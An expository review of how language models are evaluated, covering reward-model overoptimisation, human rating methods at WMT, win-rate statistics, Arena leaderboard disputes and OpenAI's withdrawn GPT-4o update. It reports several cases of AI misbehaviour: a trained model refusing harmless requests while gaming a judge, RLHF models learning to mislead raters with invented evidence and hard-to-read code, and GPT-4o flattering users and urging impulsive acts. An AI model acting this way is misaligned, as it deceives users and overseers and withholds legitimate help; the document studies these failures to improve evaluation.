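New human comparisons have the clearest support. At WMT25, people found the errors that five automatic scores together had missed. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would judge every system the following year, with no automatic preselection. The reliability of human judgments is a separate problem.

New judgments can also go back into training. A developer can stop partway, collect comparisons of the current model's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up. Covering a total distance d in k equal rounds then gives

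$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from fresh labels. It reduces the loss from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model. Taken literally, the formula means that four rounds would allow four times the peak improvement of one. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they acknowledge that such growth cannot continue for large k.

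Evidence that unrelated judges avoid interference is mixed. GPT-4.1's scores were free of most of the interference at WMT25, but on Arena-Hard it gave undeservedly high scores to Liu and colleagues' small Llama model. This may be because the training pushed more strongly towards text that exploits LLM judges in one case than in the other, or because the two judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had a shared origin. Using a judge from another developer, with different training data, is a sensible precaution. Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems if they were all trained on similar data.

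Held-out raters, who supplied none of the training comparisons, should be able to expose habits peculiar to the original raters, but experiments have hardly tested this. Böhm and colleagues had new people rate their final summaries but didn't have the original raters do the same, so their result doesn't show whether changing raters made a difference.

Early stopping follows directly from the gold-judge curves, provided that the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Aouad and colleagues derived their logarithmic limit on useful divergence from a bound on the average gain in true quality, which can be at most

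$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible responses, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the amount of data limits the gain, and further divergence only adds risk. If p is 0.01, a tenfold increase in comparisons, from 30,000 to 300,000, raises the useful divergence from 6.4 to 8.7 and the largest possible gain by about 17%, from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

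Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. But nobody can measure p from a real dataset, so researchers can use the law to work out how far to move the stopping point as data grow, but not where to set it initially.

To decide when to stop training, a developer needs a score that the training has not corrupted. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges, stopping at the peak of the gold score would have avoided the collapse. In their runs with reasoning judges, the gold score rose fastest late in training, when the Llama model was refusing harmless requests. Stopping at the highest gold score would have kept one of the worst versions of that model. A person reading a few dozen outputs every hundred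 steps would probably have noticed the refusals.

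## Studies of human raters: what pairwise choices record and miss

An evaluation in which people compare new outputs avoids the errors of reward models and LLM judges. It can still mislead, because a choice between two texts doesn't record most of what the rater noticed, and raters sometimes pick the worse text.

### What a choice leaves out

A pairwise choice records which output a rater preferred, but not how much better it was, whether either was good enough to use, or where the rejected one went wrong.

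Suppose that every translation by system A deserves a score of 90 out of 100. Nine in ten of system B's translations deserve 92, but one in ten reverses the meaning and deserves 20. If raters always pick the better translation, B wins 90% of the comparisons. Yet B's average score is 84.8, about five points below A's, and a hospital translating patient instructions would want A.

Pairwise choices have an advantage when outputs are close in quality. Lin and Lensenmayer built *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese–English translation, because they usually needed to know which of two good translations was better, not whether a translation was acceptable. The best six of their 20 anchor models scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on a version of COMET, while their scores fitted to pairwise choices ranged from 8.8 to 9.9 on a ten-point scale. The wider spread is only weak evidence that choices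 detect more real differences, since the two scales stretch scores differently. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the choices, and its own translations ranked second.

### How WMT's human evaluation changed

Until 2016, WMT evaluated systems by relative ranking, in which raters ordered several translations of a sentence, usually five. Each ranking of five gave ten pairwise choices. The results showed how a system did against that year's competitors but not how good it was. A system that happened to be compared with weak ones also had an advantage, so researchers fitted statistical models to correct for this. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, note that the scores from such models are harder to interpret than a plain average of what raters said.

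In 2017 WMT moved to direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. People use such a scale differently, and one rater's 70 may be another's 85. The organisers therefore standardised the scores:

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\text{the rater's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the rater's scores}}$$

This correction is fair only if the raters saw translations of similar quality. A strict rater and a rater who happened to get bad translations both have low averages, so the formula adjusts their scores in the same way.

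Neither method shows where a translation fails. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators mark each error in the text, name its type and grade its severity. A common weighting counts a minor error as 1 point and a major one as 5, so a wrong dosage counts as much as five awkward phrases. MQM takes a lot of expert time, and in 2024 WMT adopted a quicker method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark minor and major errors without naming their type and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100.

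When raters score outputs and mark errors, an evaluator can set a standard for acceptable work, such as a score of at least 80 with no major errors. Absolute scores can also show that a test has become too easy, because most systems then average close to 100. Win rates cannot show this, because their average over all pairs of competing systems is 50% on any test set.

Absolute scores are worse at separating strong systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed a sample of WMT's ESA ratings for eight systems and found no significant differences among seven of them. Annotators in the study also scored accuracy and fluency separately. The ranking changed with the method, so which system came out best depended partly on the raters' task.

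### Contrastive Error Span Annotation

Zouhar and colleagues designed Contrastive ESA to combine side-by-side comparison with absolute scores. The rater sees several translations of the same document, marks the errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the scale's written descriptions, a score of 85 or more means the translation conveys the full meaning and reads naturally, 45 to 60 means it needs substantial revision, and 20 or less means it should be redone from scratch.

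Two experiments tested the method with professional translators, who rated English–Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT25. A small experiment compared the old ESA with the new instructions and scale, showing one translation at a time both times. The main experiment used only the new version and varied the number of translations on the screen. It covered ten systems, one of them a human translator, and included two duplicate sets of translations to check whether raters gave the same text the same score twice.

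| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two raters | Difference between one rater's two scores | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Both differences are average gaps between scores for the same translation, so lower is better. Ranking stability is Kendall's τ between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

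Showing three translations at once worked best overall. It cut the time per segment by 31% and brought different raters' scores 3 points closer together. Individual raters were no more consistent with themselves, and the ranking was only slightly more stable.

The 31% saving is relative to the new version with one translation on screen. In the small experiment, that version took 167.3 seconds per segment, compared with 151.0 for the old ESA. If the two effects simply combine, switching from the old ESA to three translations at a time saves about 24%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different raters and systems.

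Raters also marked fewer errors with three translations on screen than with one, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected comparison to help raters notice mistakes. Time per marked error fell only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds, so more than half of the time saved came from marking fewer errors. The experiment had no agreed list of errors in each text, so it doesn't show whether raters overlooked real mistakes or stopped marking acceptable wording.

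Scores also rose when three translations were on screen instead of one. The human translator's average went from 75.5 to 81.3, and their rank from fifth to third. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two layouts, even though the written scale is identical.

A translation's position on the screen made little difference. Appearing beside stronger translations lowered a score by about 0.5 points on average, too little to change most rankings if translations are assigned to screens at random. When raters saw three translations at a time, scores on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, and scores on different screens by 17.8. Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller difference as greater consistency. It could also mean that raters score neighbouring translations too similarly, which would hide some real differences.

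### The 2026 evaluation at scale

WMT adopted the contrastive method for its 2026 evaluation and used the same judgments as the standard for testing automatic metrics. WMT (2026) planned to use dynamic sampling, in which the results so far determine what is rated next, so that people could judge every entry without a huge increase in cost.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, worked out how to do such sampling. Their simplest method rates every system a few times, then chooses the next system to rate with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 20 systems, the leader gets about 28% of the new ratings and the last system 1.4%. They prove that this allocation is the best one if all scores are equally noisy and errors are weighted by 1 over rank squared, so that errors near the top of the ranking matter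 most.

Under dynamic sampling, systems may end up with ratings on different texts, and those rated on hard texts would look worse. The researchers correct for this by assuming that each score is a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{quality of the system}+\text{easiness of the text}+\text{noise}$$

Fitting this model to the ratings estimates the missing scores, so that every system's average covers the same texts. If a system is unusually good or bad at one kind of text, its estimated scores for that kind will be wrong, and the correction can fail.

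*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 2026 ratings that the organisers released. The data cover 48 systems, with 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors. The researchers had their own system in the evaluation, and it chose among other models' translations mainly by learned metrics.

Its rank depended on the averaging method. Averaged over segments, it scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 systems. Averaged within each document first, it scored 67.4 and came 20th. Human translators who corrected machine output rose from eighth place to second, and human translation from scratch came first under both methods. The ranks changed because each speech transcript counted as one segment, while a software document could have up to 37. Speech therefore made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Anyone who computes a win rate must also choose whether to weight comparisons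 or documents equally.

The scores also showed how large the differences were and where they lay. Of the selected translations, 15.0% scored below 50, compared with 10.8% of the corrected machine translations. Raters marked 3.16 errors per segment in speech and 0.57 in software. The system scored within about 2 points of the six strongest entrants where it had selected a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points below them where it had selected one by a smaller open model. MetricX, one of the metrics the system used for selection, had rated one of those open models, TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but human raters gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54.1.

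### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate comes from a sample, so it would change if the evaluator repeated the study with new prompts and votes. For n independent comparisons and an observed win rate p, the usual 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 comparisons and a win rate of 55%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 50.6% to 59.4% and barely excludes a draw. Even if the true win rate is 55%, a study of this size has only about a 61% chance of finding a significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons, and narrowing the margin of error to one point takes about 9,500.

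The margin of error is wider for the difference between two models' win rates against the same anchor. If the errors are independent and each model has 500 comparisons, the margin is about 6.2 points, so a model with a 59% win rate isn't clearly better than one with 55%.

Votes on the same prompt are not fully independent either. If m raters judge each pair of outputs and their votes have a correlation of ρ, the n votes are worth only as much as

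$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 prompts, five raters each and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 votes count as about 227, and the margin grows to 6.5 points. Using more prompts therefore helps more than collecting extra votes on the same ones.

Allowing ties reduces noise. Suppose raters clearly prefer model A in 30% of comparisons and model B in 20%, and see no difference in the other half. If they must choose, they pick more or less at random in that half. A's expected win rate is 55% either way, but counting ties as half a win reduces the margin of error for 500 comparisons from 4.4 to 3.1 points. Ties also show that raters couldn't separate half of the pairs, which forced choices hide. Raters need clear instructions, though, or some will use the tie button to avoid difficult decisions.

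An evaluator who checks the interval around a model's win rate after every batch of votes, and stops as soon as it excludes 50%, will declare too many false winners. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. A model's evidence score starts at 1. In a simple version for close contests, each win multiplies the score by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. When the score reaches 20, the evaluator can stop and name that model the winner, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

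This takes about 600 comparisons on average if the true win rate is 55%, but only about 36 if it is 70% and the multipliers are larger (1.4 and 0.6). The evaluator can therefore use most of the votes on close contests. The full method also favours prompts for which a language model predicts a clear human preference, and corrects the evidence for this selection. In the researchers' tests, it ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

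More votes give a more precise estimate of what these raters prefer. They do not correct mistakes that the raters share.

### Confident wording and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well overall ratings reflect different kinds of error. Crowd workers rated the overall quality of outputs from several language models, and the researchers separately collected annotations of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, contradictions, repetition and refusals to answer. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect. Factual errors and inconsistencies had a much smaller effect, so a model could score well overall while making many of them.

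In a second experiment, they instructed a language model to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowd workers marked in the results with those marked by more careful expert annotators. Crowd workers missed more of the factual errors when the text was assertive, and they also gave assertive outputs higher quality scores.

If developers train a model on such ratings, it can score higher by sounding more confident, and new ratings from similar people will also be higher. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. At a given level of rated quality, outputs from a Llama 2 model trained on human feedback were more assertive than those from a Cohere model. The two models differed in many other ways, so human feedback may not be the cause.

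The crowd workers in the second experiment missed factual errors even though they were asked to mark them separately. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji reached a similar conclusion using answers with deliberate flaws. Raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately significantly improved a language model's judgments but not those of crowd workers. Separate questions can keep accuracy distinct from overall quality, but raters also need a way to check facts.

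Raters can check summaries and translations against the source. An answer about medicine or tax law may take longer to check than to write, and a rater paid per comparison has little reason to check it.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to find. They used two tasks with known correct answers, questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS), so they could measure people's mistakes directly. People judged the correctness of outputs from language models before and after RLHF, with 3 to 10 minutes for each output.

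People accepted more of the models' outputs after training, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions in QuALITY and 18 points on the programming problems in APPS. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, but on the reading questions they learnt to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones.

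A short calculation shows how this affects an evaluation. With a for the share of correct outputs, t for the share of correct outputs that raters accept and f for the false positive rate,

$$\text{approval}=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct and raters accept 70% of those. If the share of incorrect outputs they accept rises from 40% to 64%, overall approval rises from 55% to 67%, even though the model is correct no more often.

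This is stronger evidence against relying on new human judgments than the study of assertive wording, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training and knew the correct answers. People with more time, or programmers who could run a full set of tests, would presumably accept fewer wrong outputs. But much commercial rating work is also done quickly, and many real questions have no answer key. Training on human approval can also reward flattery, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed in 2025.

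Tools can help raters check more in the same time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. Such models also report bugs that don't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

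A tool that suggests errors to raters can bring an automatic proxy back into human evaluation. Translation raters might, for example, start from errors marked by xCOMET. Kanojia and colleagues compared xCOMET's marks with human ones on 542 documents from WMT25. xCOMET found 46% of the errors that people had marked, and only 20% of its marks overlapped with a human one. Raters who trusted it would miss many errors and spend time on false alarms. If developers had also used xCOMET as a training reward, its suggestions would be least reliable on the outputs that exploit its weaknesses. Giving raters access to sources, search or a code interpreter avoids this problem because they still have to decide for themselves what is wrong.

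### Professional translators and crowd workers

The choice of raters can change which system wins. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag, George Foster and colleagues had professional translators, who could see the whole document, annotate outputs from leading WMT20 systems with MQM. The translators annotated ten sets of translations, including human ones, for each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English.

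The professionals' ranking differed substantially from WMT's original ranking, which relied on crowd workers. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, while the crowd workers had rated some machine translations as highly as human ones or higher. Some automatic metrics that use embeddings agreed with the professionals' ranking better than the crowd workers did.

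MQM differs from direct assessment in its instructions as well as its raters, so the instructions could explain part of the difference in results. To separate the two effects, the researchers had both professionals and crowd workers rate translations on the same simple numerical scale. The professionals' ratings were closer to the MQM results, which suggests that expertise mattered apart from the instructions.

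The result affects how to interpret agreement studies. A metric may match crowd ratings poorly because it found errors that the crowd missed, or match them well because it learnt to miss the same errors. Whether experts are the right judges depends on the task. A professional translator is more likely than a casual reader to notice that a sentence misrepresents its source, but ordinary users know better whether a chatbot's explanation helped them.

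Training raters, as OpenAI's team did for its summarisation project, is cheaper than hiring experts. But trained raters apply the researchers' idea of a good text, so an evaluator who wants to know what the public prefers should use untrained raters.

### Length and length-controlled win rates

People and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by padding.

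Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a logistic regression to the LLM judge's choices on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human choices. For a model m and an anchor b,

$$P(m\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms stand for general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off, which limits the effect of extreme differences in length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, γ, and how each model's performance varies with difficulty, ψ. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

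Suppose the quality terms favour the anchor by 0.2, the instruction term is zero, the model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, and φ is 0.8. The total is then −0.2 + 0.61 = 0.41, which gives the model a 60% win rate. Without the length term, its win rate would be 45%.

Correcting for length made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be brief or wordy. Afterward, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

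The better agreement suggests that the LLM judge valued length more than Arena users did. The users may also have been biased toward length, but this test wouldn't show it, because it measured the correction's success by agreement with their ranking. A regression also can't tell padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they contain steps that the anchor's answers leave out, setting the length term to zero removes a legitimate advantage. Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by giving all systems the same word limit, or by asking raters separately whether an answer is complete and whether it is concise.

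BLEU and ROUGE avoid bias toward a confident tone or a persuasive argument only because their formulas do not include the reader's response. The summary that turned "no benefit" into "a benefit" would get the same BLEU score whether or not it convinced anyone, and an explanation that readers find much clearer scores higher only if its wording happens to be closer to the reference.

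## Evidence from deployed systems and public leaderboards

Experiments on preference training can change one thing at a time, but most have used small models and few raters. Public leaderboards and commercial chatbots have millions of users and high stakes, but they have no control group, and companies choose what to disclose about them. Outsiders can often see that a preference measure failed but can't tell which of several causes was responsible.

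In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 model with the leaderboard score of a different version, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that test users had seemed to like.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and then, according to Local AI Master, Arena in January 2026. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Each vote is a new human judgment from the person who wrote the prompt and presumably wanted an answer.

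Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how Arena turns votes into ratings. Arena gives each model a Bradley-Terry score and estimates all the scores together by logistic regression. Each vote is a row in the regression, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the model on the left won. Because some models appear more often than others, Arena reweights the votes, then finds the scores that make them most probable.

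Arena reports the scores on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If S is a model's score on this scale, then

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_A-S_B)/400}}$$

A should win about 51% of comparisons with B if it leads by 10 points, 57% if it leads by 50, and 64% if it leads by 100. No single anchor determines the result, because the regression uses comparisons with many opponents and accounts for their strength.

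Small leads may be due to chance, so Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. Suppose the confidence intervals of three models run from 1500 to 1510, from 1496 to 1506, and from 1480 to 1490. The second model is ranked 2, with a range of 1 to 2, because its interval overlaps the first model's but not the third's.

### Style control

Arena's users, like other raters, tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Style control estimates this effect and removes it, much as length-controlled win rates do for an LLM judge. It adds four features to the regression: the difference between the two answers in length, and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For features with values a and b in the two answers, the difference is

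$$z=\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

before a further rescaling. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The probability that A beats B becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{s}\gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

where β is a model's strength and γ is the effect of each style feature. Suppose that A wins 57% of its comparisons with B, that its answers are always twice as long, and that the coefficient for length is 0.6. Length then accounts for 0.2 of A's lead of 0.28 on the logit scale. The rest corresponds to a win rate of 52%, so A's lead shrinks from about 49 Elo points to 14.

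In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang caution that the analysis is observational and, like AlpacaEval's length correction, may remove credit for useful detail.

### The Llama 4 submission

Meta's launch announcement, which the software developer Willison reproduced, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second. The model Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later.

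Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the released version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules. Meta denied training on test sets and attributed uneven early results elsewhere to software that other companies had not yet adjusted to the new models.

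The experimental version fell only from second place to fifth with style control on, so length and formatting explain just part of its success. The rest could have come from a friendlier tone, which the four features don't measure, or from answers that were better in substance. Meta didn't release this version's weights, so outside researchers could not test it properly.

The released model was also better than its 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th of 101 models at launch on an index based on benchmarks such as mathematics tests. The Decoder points out that score differences on Arena were often small, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

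Frick and colleagues tested reward models by training nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and collecting Arena votes on them. The results give a better idea of how far preference training alone can move a score. The best version scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model and 1228 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so training closed about three-quarters of the gap to a model nearly nine times as large. Four versions ended slightly below the starting model. Only the reward model differed between the nine, so the cause of the differences in their scores is clearer than it is for Llama 4.

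### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Three weeks after Llama 4 came out, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many unnamed variants on Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

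Publishing only the best score among many variants of a model exaggerates its quality, even if the variants are identical. When models are closely matched, the standard error of an Arena score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average. Further votes after release would remove this error.

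If users prefer some variants to others, choosing the best one also brings a real gain that further votes will confirm. Much of the dispute over the size of the effect comes from whether this gain is counted. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, where the variants differ in strength, testing 20 of them raises the best score by about 50 points. In its reply, Arena estimated only the part due to chance, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also objected that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assume. A gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the scores.

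Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such noise until enough new votes arrive. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than noise would normally produce.

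Arena defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, which is true if "best" means the model that Arena's users prefer. A company that tests 27 variants on these users is doing best-of-N selection on whole models, with the leaderboard's own votes as the score.

### Unequal access to the data

Companies also learn what Arena's users ask. A developer that serves its model to Arena through its own API can collect every prompt Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a much smaller company, was 3.3%.

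Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The two sides were using different definitions. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Old prompts are useful because many of them reappear. Cohere, where most of the researchers worked, received prompts from Arena in December 2024, and 7.3% of them appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

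| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. But MMLU would hardly register an improvement in conversation, so the lack of a gain on it doesn't show that conversation failed to improve. Arena mainly objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, which makes the result weak evidence about live votes.

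The paper also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the mix of prompts changes, with English falling from more than 80% of prompts in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. A model that is strong in Russian but was dropped early keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, and that score also affects the ratings of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through a change in tasks altered the final ranking.

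Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere's own models compete on the leaderboard, as the researchers disclosed, and Arena depends on developers' cooperation. Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

### Arena's position in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules in force since April 30, 2026, deals with some of these complaints. Arena publicly lists retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. A developer that wants a listing before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, a rule that would have applied to a submission like Meta's.

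Arena still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score. It also shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Training on data like the leaderboard's is therefore an accepted use of the platform.

The leaderboard has become a large business. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its paid service analyses models' performance for AI developers and other companies, using feedback from the same community. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. Developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions, according to The Next Web (2026). A company can therefore pay to learn what Arena's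 users like, train its model to match, and then have the same users rank it.

Local AI Master's June 2026 list ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first, at about 1510 points, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. About 55 points separate the first and last models in the leading group, so the first would win only about 58% of comparisons with the last. For someone choosing among these models, cost or performance on a particular task may well matter more than rank.

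In July 2026 Arena added AutoEval ratings, which use reward models that Arena trained on its users' past choices to predict preferences instead of relying on new human votes. Arena says this provides a rating on the day a model is released, while human votes accumulate. If a developer has trained against a similar reward model, perhaps one built from Arena's public data, the two reward models may share errors. The later human votes are a useful check, because a model that falls well below its AutoEval score may have learnt to exploit reward models.

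### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also sometimes made the problem worse.

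The checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some found that the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

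The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, namely users' immediate reactions. In these new human judgments, users approved of answers that OpenAI later considered harmful, so the problem was not simply that the reward model predicted their preferences badly. A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

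The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, early use had shown a problem with the model's behaviour. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

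OpenAI's sycophantic update is the clearest known case in which training and evaluation agreed and neither detected the harm. The exact cause is less certain because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and has not published the A/B results or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data. The offline tests, some of which did not measure preference, also failed to detect the problem, so adding more metrics would have helped only if one of them had tested for sycophancy.

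### Whether BLEU or ROUGE would have caught these failures

BLEU and ROUGE would not have caught either failure, because they need reference answers and a live conversation has none. OpenAI would already have had to be testing for sycophancy to think of writing references for situations in which users wanted approval for a bad idea.

Even with good references, overlap scores could be higher for a harmful answer than for a sensible one, just as they were higher for the summary that reversed the drug trial's finding.

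BLEU might have penalised the long answers and emoticons of the experimental Llama 4 if the references were short and plain, but it could not have shown that Meta had released a different model. Private testing would also have distorted a BLEU leaderboard, because a company can pick the best of 27 variants by any score.

### What evaluators now report beside preference

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Its blocking safety tests had previously dealt mostly with malicious users. The company said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight and might let volunteers try some updates early. Outsiders cannot easily check how OpenAI weighs the evidence in a particular release.

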